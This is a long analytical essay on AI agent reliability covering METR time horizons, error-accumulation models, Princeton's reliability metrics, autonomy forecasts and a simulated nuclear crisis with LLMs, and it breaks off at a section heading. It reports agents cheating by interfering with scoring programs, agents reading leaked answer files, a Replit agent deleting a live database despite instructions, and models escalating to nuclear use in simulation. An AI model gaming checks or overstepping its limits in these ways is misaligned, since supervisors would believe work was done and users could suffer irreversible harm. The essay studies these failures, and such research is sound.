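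Weak discrimination is harder to attribute to incentives. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models lost money for every failure and could see the loss, yet most improved only slightly at telling which tasks they could solve. The penalties were only in the prompt, however, and training with them might help more. Training can improve discrimination, as the higher AUROC of the post-trained Qwen3 models shows. The architecture may still limit it, but none of these experiments isolates the architecture's effect.

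Training for calibration has had mixed results on unfamiliar material. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer trivia questions correctly, then tested the predictions on arithmetic, programming and story completion. The predictions still partly distinguished the questions the models got right from those they got wrong, but the stated probabilities were often far off. A developer can correct the probabilities with graded examples of the new task, but no such examples exist when a new kind of situation first arises.

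A different architecture wouldn't remove that difficulty, because calibration is always relative to some set of cases. Suppose a hospital lets an agent act alone only when its confidence is at least 99.9%. To be 95% sure that these decisions go wrong no more than once in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 of them without an error, all from the kind of cases the agent will face later. A large hospital could collect that many for a common decision, but no country has records of thousands of real missile attacks.

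## METR's time horizons and the argument from accumulating errors

An agent that works alone for hours may take thousands of steps, and one unnoticed mistake can ruin the result. Yann LeCun argues that language models are therefore a poor basis for long tasks. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and any wrong step ruins the task, then n steps succeed with probability

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

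With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent gets through 100 steps 90% of the time, 1,000 steps 37% of the time and 10,000 steps almost never. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.001% per step.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. If an agent repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do any harm, its effective error rate is e(1 − c). An agent that makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten would complete a 1,000-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. A programming agent can often detect a mistake from a failed test and rewrite the code, but it can't recover a file after deleting the only copy.

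The argument also doesn't establish how e changes from one model to the next. If e stays about the same, models will remain unable to complete long tasks. The best-known evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs, and agents typically work several times faster when they succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

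S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave these rounded 50% horizons in April:

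| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its abilities ended. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" according to The Decoder, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

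METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Lee's figures date from after the correction.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. In six attempts at each task of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, all six results would be the same on only about 3% of tasks. Many failures therefore seem to come from particular obstacles that stop the agent every time, rather than from the random errors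 in LeCun's formula.

### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord connected LeCun's kind of formula to METR's data by replacing steps with minutes of human working time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, so that

success = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h then works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of length h has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. With a 12-hour horizon, it would complete 80% of 3.9-hour tasks, 99% of tasks lasting about 10 minutes and 99.9% of tasks lasting about one minute.

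Ord found that this fitted METR's early results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. It did worse on later models. The table compares its predictions with METR's measurements on the original set of tasks. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, as summarized in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

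| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 h 50 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The measurements are noisy, but all three fall short of the prediction, and Opus 4.5 falls short by a factor of more than three.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had added an exponent k to the formula, making it 2^(−(t/h)^k). With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with a constant rate, a falling rate implies more success on very long tasks but shorter horizons at high reliability. With k = 0.6, the same 12-hour 50% horizon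 implies 1.8 hours at 80% and 37 seconds at 99%. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Ord took the new estimates to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. As task length goes from one hour to two, the overall success rate falls by 20%. From four hours to eight, it falls by only about 6% per hour, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to drop even though it is constant within every task.

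Zhao uses METR's repeated runs to get around this. Under a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, two successes should be no more likely than the one long success. For five frontier models on METR's original tasks, two successes were more likely, which is evidence against a falling rate. The result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and on the newer tasks it differs depending on how METR obtained the human times. Failure rates may rise during a task, or human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

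### A moving ceiling and a lasting gap

Whatever happens within a task, METR's series rules out a fixed ceiling on task length. From GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 1,440. In Ord's original model, the failure rate per minute of human work therefore fell by the same factor. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes much of the growth to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. In terms of LeCun's argument, e fell and c rose while the systems were still language models.

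The gap between usually succeeding and almost always succeeding remains. METR's original paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and METR couldn't measure 95% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length. Under Ord's first model, someone who could accept only one failure in 100 would have to limit the same agent to 10-minute tasks. The revised model lowers that limit to less than a minute.

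If horizons at every success rate keep doubling at the same pace, this gap amounts to a delay. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months, and more recent estimates are around four. Raising a 99% horizon from 10 minutes to 12 hours takes about six doublings, or about two years at the faster pace. Starting from 37 seconds, it takes about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years. METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

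Nobody has confirmed this for a 99% success rate. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If a scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on one task in 100, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. A hospital that needs an error rate below 1% can't use METR's chart as evidence that a model is reliable enough.

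### Long tasks, cheating and real work

Long benchmark tasks are scarce because people have to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but would change doubling times by less than 10%. The trend is therefore much more certain than any single horizon. But a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between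 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An agent can also sometimes cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task, for example by interfering with the program that checks its work. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs, then decides how to score them. Its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on that decision that METR did not consider the figures robust. Counting these runs as successes measures how well the model can satisfy a checker, but counting them as failures may understate what it could have done honestly. For someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, these runs are worse than ordinary failures, because the supervisor would believe the work was done.

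METR's tasks are also more forgiving than many real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight and very few tasks punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far, because a system that can't finish a clean task is unlikely to manage a messy version of it, though finishing the clean task isn't enough to show that it can.

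Data from real work suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These agents are improving quickly, but in October they failed at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. METR, however, puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

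OpenAI's figures provide another test of Ord's first model. Under that model, doubling a task's length should square the success rate, reducing it from 46% to 21%, but OpenAI's agents managed 35%. As in Zhao's analysis, the longer tasks could be of a different kind. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves finished models.

METR's newest results support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can't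 easily score work like this, so reinforcement learning is harder to apply.

### Does bounded computation limit an agent?

LeCun's argument leaves an agent some chance of completing any task. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes the stronger claim that some tasks are impossible for any language model because they take more computation than it can perform. To process N tokens, a transformer does roughly N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The number of operations doesn't depend on how hard the question is. One small Llama model did exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt.

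Sikka and Sikka then use the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that some problems can't be solved in less than a certain amount of computing time. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, and the task takes on the order of n³ steps or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They argue that a second agent can't reliably check the answer either. For example, to verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, the second agent would have to compare about 10^17 routes.

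This conclusion doesn't follow for tasks of ordinary size, because the theorem concerns how computing time grows as problems get larger without limit. A calculation with n³ steps on 16 items takes about 4,000 steps, far fewer than the Llama model's 109 billion operations. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² × d only when n is larger than d, and d is typically in the thousands. The model may still get a smaller problem wrong, but not because it has too few operations. Tasks whose number of steps grows exponentially reach the limit at much smaller sizes.

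The route example also excludes the shortcuts that real route-planning programs use to rule out most routes without trying them. A person couldn't compare 10^17 routes either, so this limit isn't specific to transformers. Many other answers, such as a completed sudoku, are much easier to check than to find.

A more general reply is that the limit applies to each token, and a model can write more tokens. Each one triggers another round of computation, so a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers immediately. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this is enough, because each round has the same limit and the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many complex tasks. They cite research from Apple in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest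 solution has over a million moves, so a model that writes out every move will probably run out of space. But a model with a programming tool can write a few lines of code that print every move.

Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model. An opinion article in the Financial Express objects that the model still has to decide when to use a tool, and that a model unable to recognize its limits "may not know when to reach for the calculator". This is a fair worry, given how poorly the models in Barkan and colleagues' study predicted their own success. But the objection now depends on how well a model judges its own abilities, rather than on computational complexity. Training can improve that judgment, and a developer can also build a harness that sends every calculation to a program, whether or not the model requests it.

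The argument is therefore a good reason to use conventional software for large exact calculations, but it has less bearing on most high-stakes judgments. For example, an agent that prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient has enough computation to avoid the mistake but overlooks the allergy.

### Forecasts of autonomy

Some developers and forecasters expect the trend to continue until agents can do tasks much longer than a day's work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. Under Ord's first model, an agent with a 50% horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, would still have a 99% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

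In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as now expecting this in 2027 "after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. thezvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

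These forecasts came after METR's November 5 report on research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the report's main finding, that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

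Larger expert panels expect much slower progress. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. The survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate a great deal of AI research without meeting that definition, so these dates conflict less than they seem to with forecasts of faster progress. The panel also answered before METR's November report.

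Some earlier forecasts overestimated AI progress, and others underestimated it. A commenter on tdo's post read the fastest curve in the *AI 2027* charts as reaching an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 that December was 27 minutes, about a ninth as long. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* places the speedup at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

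*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, from early 2026, predicted that horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer increase it so quickly. METR's older set of tasks can't be used to test this forecast, because the leading model had reached the set's 16-hour limit by May. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and cautioned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

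## Princeton's tests of agent reliability

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks may always succeed at the same tasks and always fail at the rest, or it may have an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A single success rate does not distinguish between the two. Someone deciding what to delegate would much rather have the first kind, because testing can show which tasks to hold back.

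In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference and several others in 15 models. They found that accuracy rose steadily over about two years of releases while reliability rose only a little. The Princeton University group includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they settled the list of metrics before the experiments so that their expectations wouldn't influence it.

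### Four properties from safety engineering

The researchers looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and found the same four concerns under different names. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, as aviation rules require of flight-critical software. Robustness means coping with changed conditions, such as extreme temperatures or a failed sensor. Predictability means people can tell when a system is likely to fail. Safety here means only that failures do limited harm. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or an agent with goals of its own.

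Rabanser and colleagues turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
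| Safety | The share of tasks without a broken rule, and how serious the violations are |

The Princeton group used two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. A program then checks whether the final database is correct. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and people typically answer over 90% of them correctly.

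Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers injected tool faults, renamed data fields, or had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules.

### Why an agent that always fails gets a perfect score

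Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36 on that task. An agent that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04, and one that succeeds in all five or fails in all five scores 1.

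The researchers deliberately gave constant failure a perfect score to separate how often an agent fails from how it fails. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 scores 1, while one with an 80% chance at every task scores about 0.36 in the long run, although both are 80% accurate. A company could give the 20 tasks that the consistent agent fails to its staff, but it would have to check all of the other agent's work. In practice the advantage is smaller because real tasks rarely repeat exactly, so the company would need to recognize what the failed tasks have in common, such as a certain type of file.

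*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead defines reliability as repeatable success and counts only the tasks that an agent solves on every run. This suits a buyer who mainly wants to know how much work will get done. But an agent that always fails a task and one that succeeds four times in five both score zero on that task, so the measure doesn't show whether the failures were predictable.

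The formula also doesn't fully separate consistency from accuracy. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with overall accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. A model that improves from failing almost every task to solving half of them can therefore score lower on consistency just because it has started to succeed. Scores on the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton group's public dashboard, fit this pattern. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy had the lowest consistency score, 0.55.

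Early accounts of the study give lower consistency scores, from 0.30 to 0.75, because the original formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree. The current scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. They may be slightly too high, because a small number of runs will sometimes agree by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.20 over five runs rather than 0.

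### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability is the average of an agent's scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The researchers suggest that consistent behavior is easier on τ-bench's airline tasks because the tools and rules are fixed.

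The dashboard gives these ranges for individual metrics:

| Metric | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Same result on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration (1 minus the calibration error) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AUROC (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

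Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Different settings may also have contributed. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens, but this wasn't possible for reasoning models, which ran at their normal settings.

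Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults and changed data formats, but many did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. The fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software triggered a fault on 20% of calls and then retried up to three times by itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned an error to the agent, so the high scores on this test are weak evidence that agents can recover from faults on their own.

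Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, although most agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level, and for most models there, setting aside the least confident results would not have raised accuracy. The most accurate agent on the dashboard had an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence scores would give supervisors almost no help in choosing which tasks to check.

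Newer models also broke fewer rules. The rules for τ-bench cover checking a customer's identity, changing bookings only with permission, charging the right amount, and following policy when a customer pleads or threatens to complain. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

Agents that are very different for a high-stakes decision can have the same combined safety score. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks.

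### How far the results generalize

With only 26 airline tasks, an agent with 80% accuracy fails about five, so the measure of how well it predicts its own failures depends on very few cases. The researchers also used only one harness per benchmark, and results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can change a model's performance. They plan to test widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. They used GPT-4o to score safety, although it is older than nearly all the models it judged, and they acknowledge that LLM judges have reliability problems too.

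Flawed benchmarks can distort these metrics too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. When the group removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. On GAIA, an audit found that agents could open a file containing the answers and many had gone straight to websites that published them. The group closed these loopholes for the final version of the study.

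Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real incidents, such as when a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. This is plausible but untested, because they matched the incidents to the metrics afterwards and did not run the tests on those agents.

Independent work supports the finding that agents are inconsistent, but not yet the claim that their consistency is improving slowly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the same 50 tasks were run repeatedly, the share with varying results ranged from 18.0% for GPT-Sol to 46.0% for Sonnet. Better and worse reruns cancelled out, so average scores hardly changed and did not reveal the variation. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet's results varied on 25.3%, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

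The newest models in the Princeton data date from April and May 2026. In late November the dashboard still had no results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than their predecessors on ARC-AGI-3. It is not yet known whether they are also more reliable.

### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately while agents still make mistakes, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In an appendix, they accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence and always be right. But they call this point "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and harder benchmarks keep appearing.

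Their reply is convincing for agents at 80% accuracy. But at 99.9% accuracy, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.996, so that metric would add almost nothing. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues say that for high-stakes autonomous work, reliability stops being a separate issue at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. To reach that range from the best accuracy on the dashboard, agents would have to cut their errors by a factor of 200 to 20,000.

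The researchers expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They therefore don't expect the current trend to continue in a straight line, which they note would bring reliability to 100% in three years. METR's results give some support to the hope that errors will keep falling, but METR hasn't measured success rates this high either.

The severity of mistakes also matters, even when accuracy is high. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day with 99.9% accuracy still makes ten mistakes. Ten misplaced files would matter little, but a single deleted patient record could be unacceptable.

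### Assistance, automation and acceptable failure rates

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring higher reliability from agents with more autonomy. A coding assistant's bad suggestion is usually just a nuisance if a programmer reviews it, but a mistake by an agent that issues refunds by itself takes effect at once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the group sent to the U.S. standards agency, adds that 90% accuracy may be enough for assistance but not for automation. It also describes the group's findings as preliminary.

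The lower standard for assistance makes sense only if the reviewer catches the mistakes. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, 1% of the results are still wrong. If the reviewer catches half, 5% are wrong, and the reviewer's approval may make people trust the results more. The researchers say that hardly anyone has measured how well people and agents work together on long tasks.

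Safety-critical industries set far stricter limits. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For SIL 4, the highest safety level in the industrial standard IEC 61508, Rabanser and colleagues give a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent runs without a dangerous failure. The Princeton tests include only 955 ordinary runs per agent (191 tasks, five times each). Testing alone is therefore unlikely to be enough, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue.

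These limits are also in different units, and converting a failure rate per flight hour into one per task requires knowing how many tasks an agent does in an hour. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that a count of incidents isn't a rate unless someone records how much the system was used. For example, they found that self-driving car companies in California rank differently by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by the number of times per mile.

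Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, also think a claim of reliability must define failure, describe the conditions and give evidence for the exact system in use. If someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the old evidence may no longer apply. They add two dimensions to the Princeton group's four: recoverability, or whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability, or whether people can audit and constrain the system over time. Governable autonomy requires both. An agent could score well on all twelve Princeton metrics and still be impossible to stop before it did damage.

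Pan and colleagues would also count an agent as successful when it recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. On GAIA, only the correct answer counts, so an agent that handed off the case would fail the task.

Industry guidance has begun to use some of this work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends the Princeton metrics for testing financial agents but rejects combining them into a single score. It instead recommends setting a minimum for each metric before the runs begin, so that an agent can't make up for broken rules with good calibration and nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results.

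## Simulated nuclear crises and the dispute over autonomous weapons

The Princeton group could score its agents because every task had a correct result. A decision in a nuclear crisis has no correct result to score against, and no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so developers have no past cases to test a system on. Simulated crises are the usual substitute. The best-known simulation with recent LLMs appeared in February 2026, nine days before Anthropic publicly refused to let the U.S. military use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

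### Payne's simulation

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, doesn't think anyone plans to give a language model launch authority. But in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he points out that models are starting to advise human strategists, and he expects militaries to use them soon for combat decisions below the nuclear level.

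Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model first wrote a reflection on the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

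The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the value Payne gave each one. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was worth 125, a tactical strike on a military target 450, a threat against major cities 850 and full nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

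The table shows how far each model went. Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats, counting both seats when it played itself, and the percentages are shares of those 14.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical use or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a strategic threat or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
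| Wins in 12 games against other models | 8 | 4 | 6 |

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

### How many games saw nuclear strikes

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the same figure in its headline to signalling, which can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Payne's paper gives 95% in one passage as the share of games in which both sides signalled, and in another as the share with tactical nuclear use.

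The second claim is hard to confirm. Its 95% figure means 20 of the 21 games, which is the highest possible number because in one game GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond signalling. Across the tournament, 32 of the 42 seats reached 450 or higher, which is consistent with anything from 16 to 20 games, depending on how often both sides reached that level.

The number of games with actual strikes may be lower still, because Payne's category of tactical use covers everything from 450 up, including the actions at 850 and 950, which are threats. Payne reports three occasions when a side threatened a strategic attack though neither had yet used a nuclear weapon. If the true total is 20 and no strike followed in those cases, the number of games with strikes could be as low as 17. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often opponents backed down after an action at 450 or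 above, 18% in one place and 14% in another.

The totals also include accidents. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. A threat against the opponent's forces is one step below a tactical strike on the list, so a one-step accident could turn that threat into a strike.

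Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from this rule. It had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes (725) in the other. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* therefore incorrectly reports that no model chose it voluntarily.

The ironically titled forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make an action more extreme, and that the paper counts the results of these accidents as the models' own behavior. It suggests that Claude may have been luckier than GPT-5.2. This is a fair point, since Claude often chose 850, and an accident that pushed this two steps higher would have started a full nuclear war.

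Payne sees GPT-5.2's choice of 950 as a sign of restraint, because the model stopped just short of the maximum. But at 950, any accident leads to full nuclear war. The paper doesn't say whether the models had information about the odds. Even so, a cautious leader would want a margin for error larger than one step.

### Restraint that depended on the scenario

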